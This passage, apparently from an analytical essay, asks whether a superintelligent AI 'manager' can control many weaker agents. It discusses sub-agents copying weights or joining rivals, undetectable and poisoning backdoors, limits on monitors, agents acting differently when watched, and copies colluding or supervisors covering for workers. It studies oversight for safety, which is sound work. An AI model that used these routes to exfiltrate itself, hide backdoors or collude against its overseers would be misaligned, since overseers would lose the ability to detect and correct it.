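A sub-agent could avoid most of this race by copying the manager. A trained network is a file of numbers, and like von Neumann's copier, a sub-agent can copy it without understanding it. Even a driver that could never design an AI might manage this. If the file holds two terabytes, sending it over a gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. The manager could stretch that to six months by limiting every outgoing connection to a megabit per second.

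A sub-agent that stole a copy of the manager would have a system that probably shares the manager's goals and might report the theft. To turn the copy into a rival, the sub-agent would have to retrain it, and could easily give it goals that neither the sub-agent nor the manager wants. The copy would also need a lot of hardware. Still, it would start with everything the manager had learned, which a rival built from scratch would have to learn for itself.

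The sub-agent could instead join an existing opponent. This takes hardly any ability, since the opponent may need only a password or an open gate. If the opponent has 500 units to the manager's 1,000 and grows at the faster rate in the example, it catches up in about four months. If it has 900 units, it may not have to grow faster, because a group of sub-agents that brings it 60 of the manager's units would put it ahead by 960 to 940.

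These routes weaken the manager's best defence, which is to keep its workers below the construction threshold. That threshold applies to building a rival from parts. An agent too weak to build one may still copy a file or open a gate, so the manager has to rely on controlling access.

### What a rival would mean for people

Gans's conclusion that a paperclip AI leaves people no worse off depends on each successive AI declining to build a power-seeker. If one research agent does build one, people are at risk along with the manager. In the jungle model, whichever AI is stronger can take what people have, so people gain nothing when one AI defeats the other.

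People could lose a great deal before either AI won, even if neither AI was hostile to them. In the example above, the two AIs together have about 1,000 units of resources at the start and about 100,000 when their resources are equal. If resources mean land, metal and electricity, much of the increase would have to come from what people now use. Each AI would also have reason to attack the other's power supply and computer networks, and hospitals and water pumps depend on the same systems.

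A manager that cared about people would also be at a disadvantage. It could spend resources protecting them, but a rival with no such concern could put everything into growth or threaten people to extract concessions. Under this pressure, the manager might ask its human supervisors to approve its actions faster or to stop checking them. Chan and colleagues point out that human institutions may not speed up along with AI, so the supervisors would have to choose between slowing down the manager's defense of them and letting it act unchecked.

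People might gain something from the conflict if both AIs needed their help. As long as people run the mines and power stations, they can refuse to supply one side or demand terms from both. They lose this advantage once either AI can run those facilities itself.

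## What can even a far smarter overseer not find out?

The manager's worst mistake in the race with a rival is noticing the rival too late. More intelligence would help the manager notice earlier, but some things stay hidden from any overseer, however intelligent. Löb's theorem limits what the manager can prove about a worker that shares its proof system. The theory of computation, cryptography and statistics impose further limits, which hold even when the worker is very simple.

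### Programs that no test can sort

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then use it to write another program, C. Given the code of any program, C uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. C then runs forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When C is given its own code, it therefore stops if H predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts that it will stop. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

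Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem is that no test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. For instance, no general test can determine whether two programs stop on exactly the same inputs. The manager therefore has no method that can determine, for every update, whether it has changed a worker's behaviour.

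Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these theorems to AI. They suppose that someone has a test for whether any given program will harm people. For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful if T ever halts. The new program does harm if and only if T halts, so the test for harm would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, they conclude that no procedure can stop it whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it would not.

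The same theorems apply to a superintelligence that checks its workers, because they cover every test a computer can carry out. Even a simple worker can escape such a test. In the "busy beaver" problem, researchers look for small programs that do as much as possible before they stop. Alfonseca and colleagues mention one that Pavel Kropitz found in 2010. It has six internal states and two symbols, so a table of twelve instructions fully describes it, yet it runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it stops. That is too many steps for a manager to find out that it stops just by watching it run.

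Researchers know that this program stops because they found shortcuts for working out what it does, and a more intelligent overseer would find more. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, every attempt to prove that about 40 programs with five states run forever had failed. An online collaboration settled the last of them in 2024. But no single method can settle all the larger programs, so a more intelligent overseer could check more programs but never all of them.

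### Building only what the manager can check

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge thinks people have read too much into this argument. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for every program, whereas an engineer wants to know about a particular one. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops.

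Engineers can also write programs so that they are easy to check with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that this works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think it can't help with a superintelligence, which would need very general abilities to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER replies that even such a system need not run arbitrary programs. The objection hardly applies to the factory manager, because a driver doesn't need such general abilities.

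The manager can also make the question easier by switching a driver off after every shift. It then no longer needs to know what the driver would do if it ran forever. It can find out whether the driver would open the furnace valve during a particular shift by running a copy through that shift. But there are too many possible shifts to try them all. If the driver receives one of ten signals every minute for eight hours, there are 10⁴⁸⁰ possible sequences. So the manager needs an argument that covers every sequence at once, and the simplest is that the driver's program has no connection to the valve.

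For more complicated workers, the manager can build only those whose programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. Rice's theorem allows this because the check doesn't have to be right about every program. Its only mistakes are rejections of harmless workers, and the manager can usually design another worker that is easier to check. A more intelligent manager rejects fewer harmless workers because it can find proofs for more kinds of program.

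This reply is weakest for the research agent, which writes and runs new programs. The manager could require a safety proof for each program, but the agent would then have to leave out useful programs that it couldn't prove safe. Someone would also have to define "safe" precisely enough for a proof. CSER itself warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice, even when they are predictable in principle.

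With neural networks, the difficulty is even more a matter of definition. A typical network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, so it will certainly finish. But the manager has no definition of good behaviour in terms of the network's billions of parameters.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography creates a different obstacle. A computer may be able to answer a question about a program, but only after far more time than anyone has. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used this fact to hide behaviour in a model.

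In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company gives the model a backdoor, a hidden way to change its output. Anyone who knows the secret key can get an application approved by changing a few minor digits, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate, because ordinary applications almost never trigger the backdoor by chance.

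One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The company adds a step that treats the minor digits of each application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some altered applications wouldn't let it make new ones. But a bank that could read the model's code, rather than only submit applications and look at the answers, might notice the extra step.

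Another version stays hidden even from a bank that can read everything. It works for random Fourier features, a simple learning method that begins by drawing random numbers. The company uses the bank's data and follows the method exactly, except that it replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden pattern. The bank may inspect the finished model, the training data and the numbers themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the model, can distinguish this model from an honest one if a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. They built a similar backdoor for a simple kind of neural network and left open whether other popular training methods allow one.

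Their proofs depend on unproven assumptions, and a superintelligence might refute one by discovering a fast solution to the underlying problem. If the assumptions are true, no amount of intelligence helps, because they rule out every efficient method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Extra computing power doesn't help much either. An overseer that made 10³⁰ guesses per second would need about 2 × 10³⁹ years to try half of the possible 256-bit secrets. Cryptography is designed to let people with cheap computers keep secrets from opponents with far better ones, so in principle a weak agent can use it to keep secrets from a strong one.

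### Who could plant one?

Someone has to plant a backdoor like this deliberately, by choosing the key and then controlling either the model's weights (its parameters) or the random numbers used in training. If the manager trains its drivers itself, using random numbers it drew itself, nobody else has the opportunity to plant one.

The manager might let sub-agents run the training to save time. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. These precautions are enough if the trainer contributes only computing power, but they are much less useful if it also contributes expertise, because the client then has no standard procedure to hold it to. The manager can therefore let a driver look after the training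 computers at little risk, but a research agent that invents new training methods is in the same position as the bank's supplier.

Removing a backdoor without finding it is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Adding random noise to the model's inputs can disrupt the trigger, but only if the client knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that withstands it.

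A worker that only supplies training data has less opportunity to hide a backdoor. It could insert poisoned examples, which teach the model to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that cryptography can't protect the rule for the trigger if the rule reaches the model only through the labels on these examples. If the model can learn the rule this way, a defender with as many labelled examples as the model had can repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient learner, the model can't learn it, and the attack fails.

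Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the trigger was a high number in a secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models classified 86 to 94 per cent of new lists correctly, and the defenders' models 85 to 93 per cent. In another test, the trigger depended on a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. Both sides scored about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The attackers' models had merely memorised many of their training examples.

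The defenders in these tests started with labelled examples of the trigger. A manager that has never seen a worker misbehave has no such examples, and Kaneko's theorem is about working out a trigger, not discovering that there is one. An existing method that searches a model for likely triggers can supply some. It worked well enough when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings of text, but with ten it usually failed to reconstruct the trigger accurately, even with 10,000 examples.

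So undetectable backdoors are a minor worry for a manager that trains all its agents itself, but a serious one for a manager that takes agents from others or lets sub-agents train the next generation. The manager may also carry a backdoor, since people or earlier AIs trained it. If it builds its workers by copying parts of its own network, it could pass on a backdoor it cannot find.

### When good and bad conduct leave the same record

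Even an overseer with unlimited computing power needs evidence. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit on what any monitor can conclude from a single record of an agent's conduct:

accuracy ≤ ½ + TV/2

Accuracy here is the average of the share of records of good conduct that the monitor approves and the share of records of bad conduct that it blocks. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the records of good and bad conduct differ. It is 0 if both kinds of conduct produce each record equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both.

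Suppose the manager knows only whether a truck arrived late. Honest drivers are late on 30 per cent of trips, and drivers who stop to sell some of the steel are late on 50 per cent. The total variation distance (TV) between the two cases is 0.2, so the manager's accuracy can't exceed ½ + 0.2/2, or 60 per cent. It reaches this limit by treating every late trip as a theft. It approves 70 per cent of the honest trips and blocks 50 per cent of the thefts, which averages 60 per cent.

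A monitor's accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the share of good records it approves and the share of bad records it approves. TV is the largest value this difference can take under any rule for sorting the records. This limit doesn't depend on the monitor's intelligence, so a superintelligence that knew only whether the truck was late would do no better than a clerk with the same information.

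The manager can do much better by collecting more records. Over 100 independent trips, an honest driver will be late about 30 times and one who steals on every trip about 50 times. If the manager accuses every driver who is late at least 40 times, it will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But more records don't help against a driver who steals only once, or if thieves are late exactly as often as honest drivers.

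Xu also measured how far real monitors fall short of the limit. An AI service handled the private data of many customers. A customer asked for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor had to judge whether the service had given out someone else's. Xu constructed the cases so that TV was known exactly. When TV was 0, the wrong detail looked just as plausible as the right one, and all nine language models tested scored about 50 per cent, which is the best anyone could do. When TV was 1, every leaked detail was of the wrong kind. For example, a customer who asked for a delivery address might be given "O+", a blood group. A 20-line program that checked each detail against a list of possible values scored 100 per cent, while the models averaged 60.9 per cent and the best scored 70.

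The models ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Xu detected no tendency for the more capable ones to do better, but with only nine models, the test could have missed a weak or moderate relationship. Xu then added an instruction to check whether each detail was of the right kind for the question. This raised the average score of seven of the models from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent, closing 61 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. When TV was 0, the instruction made no difference, as the theorem requires.

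So these models could mostly do the check but didn't think of it. None was close to the strongest models of late 2026, and a superintelligence would probably notice that a blood group is not an address. More intelligence should therefore bring an overseer closer to the limit, but only better evidence can raise it.

### Getting a better record

The manager controls much of its workers' surroundings, so it can often collect better evidence. It can put cameras in the trucks or weigh the steel at both ends. It can also read the driver's activations. If the intention to steal leaves any trace in them, the records of honest and dishonest drivers differ more than their arrival times do.

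Some questions are about the difference between two situations, such as whether a driver behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching. The manager can't answer this from a single record of good behaviour, but it can run a copy of the driver twice, changing only the signs that someone is watching, and compare the results.

Xu's experiment shows why the service has to be run a second time. Xu told the models to imagine how the service would have answered if another customer's data had been different, and then to compare the two answers. They scored 50.4 per cent, and the imagined answer matched the real one only 1.2 per cent of the time. When Xu ran the service again and gave the models both answers with the same rule for comparing them, they scored 90.0 per cent. With both answers but no rule, they scored 65.8 per cent. A superintelligence with the worker's code might be able to work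 out the second run by itself, but it would then in effect be running the worker.

Greater intelligence only partly reduces the work of comparing runs. A worker may vary its behaviour at random, so two runs can differ by chance. To detect a difference of size ε in how often the worker does something, the manager needs a number of runs roughly proportional to 1/ε². For a difference of one in a thousand, this is about a million runs.

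The manager also has to decide what to compare. When Xu's monitors compared only the detail the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7 per cent of leaks in that detail but only 1.4 per cent of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they looked for any difference, they caught 90.4 per cent of the leaks elsewhere but also blocked 75.7 per cent of the harmless answers. Intelligence helps here, because a better judge of which differences matter would do better than these monitors. It also helps the manager make both runs look real, as with the simulated warehouse.

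Xu's remedy worked less consistently on a second problem, detecting whether a model agrees with whatever its user believes. The average score with two runs and a rule was 83.9 per cent, but individual models' scores ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. Xu did not test whether the method reveals agents that behave differently when watched, although that question has the same form.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

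Knowing about a problem helps only if the overseer can respond to it. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) expresses this as a law about variety, meaning the number of different states something can be in. For example, a photographer with twenty subjects that each need a different exposure must have a camera with at least twenty settings.

Ashby derived the law from a game. One player picks a row of a table, and the other sees the choice and picks a column. The entry where they meet is the outcome. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column. If there are nine rows and three columns, the second player can't limit the outcomes to fewer than 9/3 = 3, however well they play. In the factory, the rows could be nine different faults and the columns three possible repairs. If each repair leads to a different result for each fault, the manager can't get the same result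 every time. When variety is measured in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

The law also limits an overseer by how much information it can receive and send. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. That is 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the ten million the enemy can produce. A cleverer general would make better use of those reports but would still miss most of what the enemy was doing. Ashby applied the same reasoning to Hitler, whose power to regulate Germany he put at "just 1 man-power", though he admitted that the future would have to test this.

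Later writers have applied the law to AI. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue that people can't oversee a company's AI agents without help, because the agents can behave in far more ways than people can respond to. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue against relying on a single audit, because the agents keep producing new behaviour afterwards. The paper describes this as an application of the law, not a proof. According to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), engineers should make sure that an overseer has an adequate communication link before they try to improve its decisions.

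A controller can be less complex than what it controls, though people often think the law rules this out. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that many disturbances do no harm even if nobody responds to them, because something passive absorbs them, as a tortoise's shell absorbs bites. The full version of the law subtracts this buffering as well. A bacterium can find food and avoid poison in a complicated environment with only two actions, moving randomly more often or less often. Similarly, a locked gate stops a thousand different plans for stealing steel without the manager having to know about any of them.

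The manager also doesn't have to control everything its workers do. If it cares only that the steel arrives, the drivers may take any of a million routes without adding to the variety the manager must deal with. So the law doesn't rule out a manager governing 10,000 workers, or even workers more complex than itself.

The law also doesn't guarantee control to an overseer with many possible responses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a controller can do from what it will do, and applies the law to the latter. A manager with a hundred ways to stop a theft has no useful variety if it always chooses the wrong one. Intelligence helps it choose and may help it invent new responses, but a superintelligence whose only control is an on/off switch still has only two responses.

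If the workers produce more variety than the manager can handle, the manager can limit what they are able to do, which makes them less useful. Or it can increase its own capacity with more sensors, faster connections and sub-agents that inspect the workers. But the inspectors need governing too, and the manager may depend on their reports for most of what it knows about the rest of the factory.

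## Does control hold when the weaker agents are many, distant or able to combine?

A manager that can control any one of its workers may still lose control of 10,000. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 10,000 agents, it rises to 99.995 per cent. To bring that down to 1 per cent, the manager would have to make each agent a thousand times less likely to fail.

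Whether it needs to do so depends on how much harm a single agent can do. Among the 1,000 agents, the manager should expect about one failure, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. If the factory is in danger only when ten agents fail at once, it is quite safe. If one failure is enough, as with the program that controls the electricity, each additional agent with that kind of access adds to the danger. The manager can still hire thousands of drivers while giving very few agents such access.

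### Copies that fail together

Agents that are copies of one model don't fail independently, because they have the same parameters. If one copy steals when a gate is left unlocked, the others probably will too. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 63 per cent if they fail independently and 0.1 per cent if they always fail together, but in the second case all 1,000 fail at once. The average number of failures is one in both cases.

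The manager could instead use ten designs that fail independently of one another, with 100 copies of each.

| Staff of 1,000 | Chance of any failure | Chance that at least 100 fail | Chance that at least 200 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 63% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Ten designs, 100 copies each | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0045% |
| One design, 1,000 copies | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

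Ten designs are about 22 times safer than one if the manager can survive 100 failures but not 200, but ten times more dangerous if 100 failures would ruin it.

Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. They receive different orders and see different things, and a language model's output is usually partly random. A fault in one loading bay affects the few workers there, while a bad software update reaches all of them. Different designs can also fail together if the manager trained them on the same data.

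Copies are easier to test, because whatever the manager learns about one applies to the rest, and it can correct a fault in all of them at once. But a fault it misses remains in every copy. The company in *AI 2027* runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, so one training failure leaves it with 300,000 misaligned researchers.

### Weak agents that pool their power

Gans assumes that people can't form coalitions, so an AI in his jungle only has to be stronger than the strongest human to take everything. If people could combine their strengths, the AI would have to be stronger than all of them together. Coalitions would therefore be good for people, but they would be bad for the factory manager. If the manager has a strength of 1,000 and each of its 10,000 drivers has a strength of 1, any 1,001 drivers could overpower it by combining.

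Gans's third condition for a control problem would then have to compare the manager with the strongest group its drivers could form. To be safe from every possible group, the manager would have to keep each driver's strength below a tenth of a unit. That may defeat the purpose of hiring them, because the manager wants many drivers for what they can do together.

The strengths of weaker agents don't always add up. Ten thousand drivers can block every road to the plant, but they may not be able to devise a plan that a superintelligence wouldn't foresee. They also have to recruit one another. If each driver they approach has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others, the plot has about a 90 per cent chance of staying secret after they approach ten drivers, and about a one in 23,000 chance after they approach 1,000. The manager can lower these odds further by rewarding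 informers or by posing as a conspirator.

Recruiting for a plot is much easier among copies of the same AI. If one copy would keep quiet, the others probably would too, so the plot can grow with little added risk of exposure. Copies' ability to predict one another, which Salib hoped would help AIs hold back, would help them revolt just as well. If the manager uses a mix of different agents, someone is more likely to object.

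### Control loss in a hierarchy

With 10,000 workers, the manager will probably want supervisors, and perhaps supervisors of supervisors. The economist Williamson (1967) argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* that such layers limit how large a firm can profitably grow. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If each level carries out 90 per cent of what the level above intends, then after five steps of delegation 59 per cent (0.9⁵) of the manager's intentions are carried out.

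Williamson took his evidence for this loss from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who passed stories and drawings along a chain of people (quoted in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*). In one, eighteen people in turn redrew an owl from the previous person's sketch, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. People in these chains often believed they had passed on everything important. Williamson concluded that a firm loses control even if its employees want exactly what their superiors want, though it loses more if they don't.

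The loss at each step of delegation limits growth. Suppose a worker who followed the manager's intentions perfectly would produce goods worth 1.5 times what it costs to run, and each step of delegation reduces that output by 10%. Each supervisor oversees ten agents, and supervisors cost nothing. After three steps there are 1,000 workers, and each produces 0.9³ × 1.5 = 1.09 times its cost, so the factory makes a small profit on each. A fourth step brings 10,000 workers, but each produces only 0.98 times its cost, so the factory loses money.

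An AI manager could avoid some of this. Its written orders can reach every worker unchanged, and it can read the original data instead of a supervisor's summary. If it and its supervisors can each oversee 100 agents, it reaches 10,000 workers in two steps and keeps 81 per cent control. With only ten agents each, it would need four steps and keep 66 per cent. But in a longer version of his model, Williamson assumed that a supervisor with more subordinates has less control over each.

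Misinterpretation is harder to fix. A supervisor told to keep the gates secure has to decide what that means when a delivery arrives at midnight. Most misinterpretations only waste work, but one might weaken a ban on lending out keys, so the manager should send its most important rules directly to the workers.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and conjecture that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if its surroundings never change. By "uncontrollable" they mean that so little reliable information reaches the organisation's leaders that they can no longer work out what has gone wrong. They support the conjecture with a computer simulation in which the quality of communication varies over time, so the strength of that support depends on how well the simulation describes real organisations.

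### Random checks and collusion

Economists have replied to Williamson with a model that Calvo and Wellisz published in 1978. As Mookherjee (2009) describes it in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, employees lose pay for any time that a supervisor catches them not working. They don't know when they will be checked, so one supervisor can keep several people working, and someone higher up can do the same to the supervisors. If the owner earns more by supervising workers than by doing the work alone, the owner can repeat this arrangement at level after level, and profits grow without limit. But if employees know when someone is watching, they work only at those times, and the owner's time again limits the size of the firm.

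Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result, which they think needs "brave additional assumptions", and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. Mookherjee reports that the result still holds under many changes that make the model more realistic. Part of the disagreement is about what goes wrong in a hierarchy. Calvo and Wellisz deal with people who don't want to work. Random checks can change those people's behaviour, but they do little to help a supervisor that works hard on an order it has misunderstood.

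The reply should apply fairly well to AI workers that care about something the manager can take away, even if it isn't pay. A superintelligence could also make its checks very hard to predict. But Calvo and Wellisz assume that supervisors report honestly, and in 1986 Jean Tirole examined what happens when they don't.

In Tirole's model, conditions are sometimes so good that a worker could produce a lot with little effort. The owner can't see this, but the supervisor sometimes has evidence of it. The worker gains if the owner doesn't find out, so it bribes the supervisor to hide the evidence. The owner can respond by paying the supervisor for such evidence and by weakening the worker's incentives, so that the worker gains less from hiding it. This usually lowers the owner's profit, because a cautious supervisor wants extra pay for accepting an uncertain income and the worker puts in less effort.

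In the factory, a supervisor that shares a driver's goals may cover for it without a bribe. Mookherjee describes later models that add outside auditors, or give supervisors overlapping territories so that the owner can compare their reports. In the models with overlapping territories, a firm can again grow without limit under reasonable conditions. The manager could use different designs for the two supervisors in each overlapping pair, which would make them less likely to hide the same things.

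### Cancer in large bodies

In the lectures that introduced the construction threshold, von Neumann also discussed reliability in large systems. He put the human nervous system at 10¹⁰ neurons, each active ten times a second for 60 years, which makes about 2 × 10²⁰ activations. If a single error could be fatal, the chance of error per activation would have to be about 0.5 × 10⁻²⁰, and he doubted that neurons were anywhere near that reliable. He concluded that organisms survive because they work around errors. This probably requires autonomous parts that can reorganise themselves and take control in an emergency, and he warned that such parts may become antagonistic, so that "they are no longer friendly and cooperative".

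Cancer is a well-measured example of parts that stop cooperating. A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells, and a single one can start a tumour. *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) describes how bodies prevent this. Signals from the rest of the body tell cells when to stop dividing, and mutated cells can destroy themselves. Many cells can't get food directly and depend on what the body delivers. Cells also can't leave a harmful neighbour behind, so the body needs an immune system to find and remove it. For the factory manager, the rough equivalents are permissions, off switches, budgets and inspectors.

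Even so, 39.2 per cent of men and 38.7 per cent of women in the United States develop cancer at some point, and 17.7 per cent of men and 16.4 per cent of women die of it, according to the American Cancer Society's *Lifetime Probability of Developing (2019, 2021-2022) or Dying (2021-2023) from Cancer, US* (2026). These figures exclude the most common skin cancers. If cells failed independently, a risk of 39 per cent would mean that about one cell in 60 trillion starts a cancer during a lifetime, counting only the cells alive at any one time. A safeguard that very rarely fails for any one agent can therefore still fail quite often somewhere in a large group.

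If every cell carried the same risk of cancer, large animals would have far more cancer than small ones. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, illustrates this with the same formula that gives 63 per cent for 1,000 agents. At a risk of one in a million per cell, about 1 per cent of animals with 10,000 cells would develop cancer, compared with 95 per cent of those with three million. Richard Peto noticed in the 1970s that large animals don't have far more cancer, which biologists call Peto's paradox. People have 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live 30 times as long, but their cancer rate is not thousands of times higher.

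Biologists disagree about how to describe the pattern. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 263 species, larger ones had more cancer, and concluded that the paradox is false. *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) replied that Peto never said size makes no difference, and that the puzzle is why it makes so little. Simons reads Butler's data as showing that cancer rates rise from about 2.5 to 7 per cent while body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold.

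The evidence is also limited. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed seven datasets and found that heavier mammals had more malignant tumours but fewer deaths from cancer. Both estimates were very uncertain because researchers had examined few animals of most species.

But both sides accept that large animals have less cancer than their cell counts alone would predict. Butler and colleagues estimate that an Asian elephant has the cancer rate expected of an animal a tenth its size. They also note that elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that suppresses tumours. Within a species, where individuals have similar defences, size does raise the risk. Taller people get more cancer than shorter people, as Lynch (2025) notes in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*. A manager that hires ten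 times as many workers under its old safeguards should therefore expect more failures, but improving the safeguards as it grows may prevent most of the increase.

A superintelligence might control weaker agents much better than a body controls its cells, because natural selection can't foresee a new kind of tumour and favours defences only as far as they help animals reproduce. Dujon and colleagues note that these defences use energy that an animal needs for other things. In the United States, 88 per cent of people diagnosed with cancer are 50 or older, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026). Most people have had their children by that age, so selection against cancer is weak. The manager can look for failures before they happen, and it has reason to prevent them however old the factory is.

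Cancer cells, however, can't plan. Maley and colleagues report that the cells do cooperate, and that clusters which break away together seem better at spreading through the body. But these abilities have to evolve anew in almost every patient, and they nearly always disappear when the patient dies. Rebellious workers could plan ahead and tell workers at the next plant what they had learned. Workers are safer than cells in one respect, because a tumour grows when its cells divide, while a driver that can't copy itself has to win over other drivers one at a time.

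### Probes beyond reach

All these safeguards work best when the manager can reach its workers quickly. If it opens a plant ten light years away, a report from the plant takes ten years to arrive, and the answer takes another ten. If the machines there double in number every year, one faulty machine could have a million descendants before the answer arrives.

Scientists interested in extraterrestrial life have argued about a similar problem since the early 1980s. The physicist Frank Tipler reasoned that an advanced civilisation would explore the galaxy with self-replicating probes, or von Neumann probes. Ornstein summarised the argument in a letter to *Physics Today*, writing that if other civilisations existed, the galaxy would be so full of their machines that we could not have missed them.

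In *Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), Carl Sagan and William Newman answered that a prudent civilisation would never build such probes. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) explains their worry that a mutation could lead the probes to destroy their makers' home or turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Gans's AI holds back for a similar reason. But a probe that starts out no more powerful than its maker can still become powerful, and therefore dangerous, by multiplying.

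In the paper that Sagan and Newman were answering, Tipler had conceded that mutation was a danger. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) reports his defence that evolution has no foresight, whereas intelligent engineers would design the probes with care. The 2011 paper supports him with the example of computer memory, which refreshes every bit thousands of times a second with almost no errors.

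Simple error correction can greatly reduce how often instructions change as probes reproduce. If copying an instruction goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 63 per cent of lines of descent will have a changed instruction after 100 generations. Suppose each probe instead carries three copies and follows the majority, restoring all three before it reproduces. The instruction then changes only if at least two copies go wrong in the same generation, which happens about 0.03 per cent of the time, so about 3 per cent of lines will have a changed instruction after 100 generations.

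However, perfect instructions may not prevent errors from accumulating. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) points out that machines cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy. A slightly inaccurate probe may build a worse one, and later generations can deteriorate "without a single bit being changed" in their software. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that intact instructions do prevent errors from accumulating. This claim is more plausible if each machine can sense and correct its own errors, as the simulated robot arm can.

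Even a very low error rate becomes a problem when there are enough probes. If copying a probe produces a mutant one time in a billion, the chance of any mutant after 20 doublings is about 0.1 per cent. After 40 doublings, the probes have made about a trillion copies, and the maker should expect around 1,100 mutants. Most would probably just work badly, but a few might multiply faster or attack the others.

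Researchers have modelled mutant probes that prey on normal ones. The 2013 paper on slingshot dynamics predicts that these mutants would have trouble catching their prey, since all the probes travel outwards at the same top speed. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers giving probes a way to recognise their own kind and a code that disables any that mutate. It advises against linking recognition to how probes gather resources, because one mutation could then damage both and produce a predator. The disabling code can also mutate, and might then only shorten the predator's life.

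Much of this research is about whether probes could fill the galaxy, which only requires that they reproduce faster than they fail. Controlling them would take much more, because a fleet can keep spreading long after most of its probes have stopped doing what their maker wanted. The factory manager could send an overseer with the machines, but it would need enough intelligence to deal with surprises alone, and the manager would have just as much trouble correcting it as correcting the machines.

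A limit on reproduction is simpler. If every machine carries a counter that stops its line after ten generations, one machine can give rise to only about 1,000. Large rodents have a comparable defence. Dujon and colleagues note that rodent species over 10 kilograms suppress telomerase, an enzyme that lets cells keep dividing, so their cells stop after a limited number of divisions. A counter can mutate too, but if the error rate is one in a billion per copy and only 1,000 copies are made, the chance is about one in a million. That figure holds only if the machines aren't intelligent enough to remove the counter themselves.

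## What do experiments on capability gaps show?

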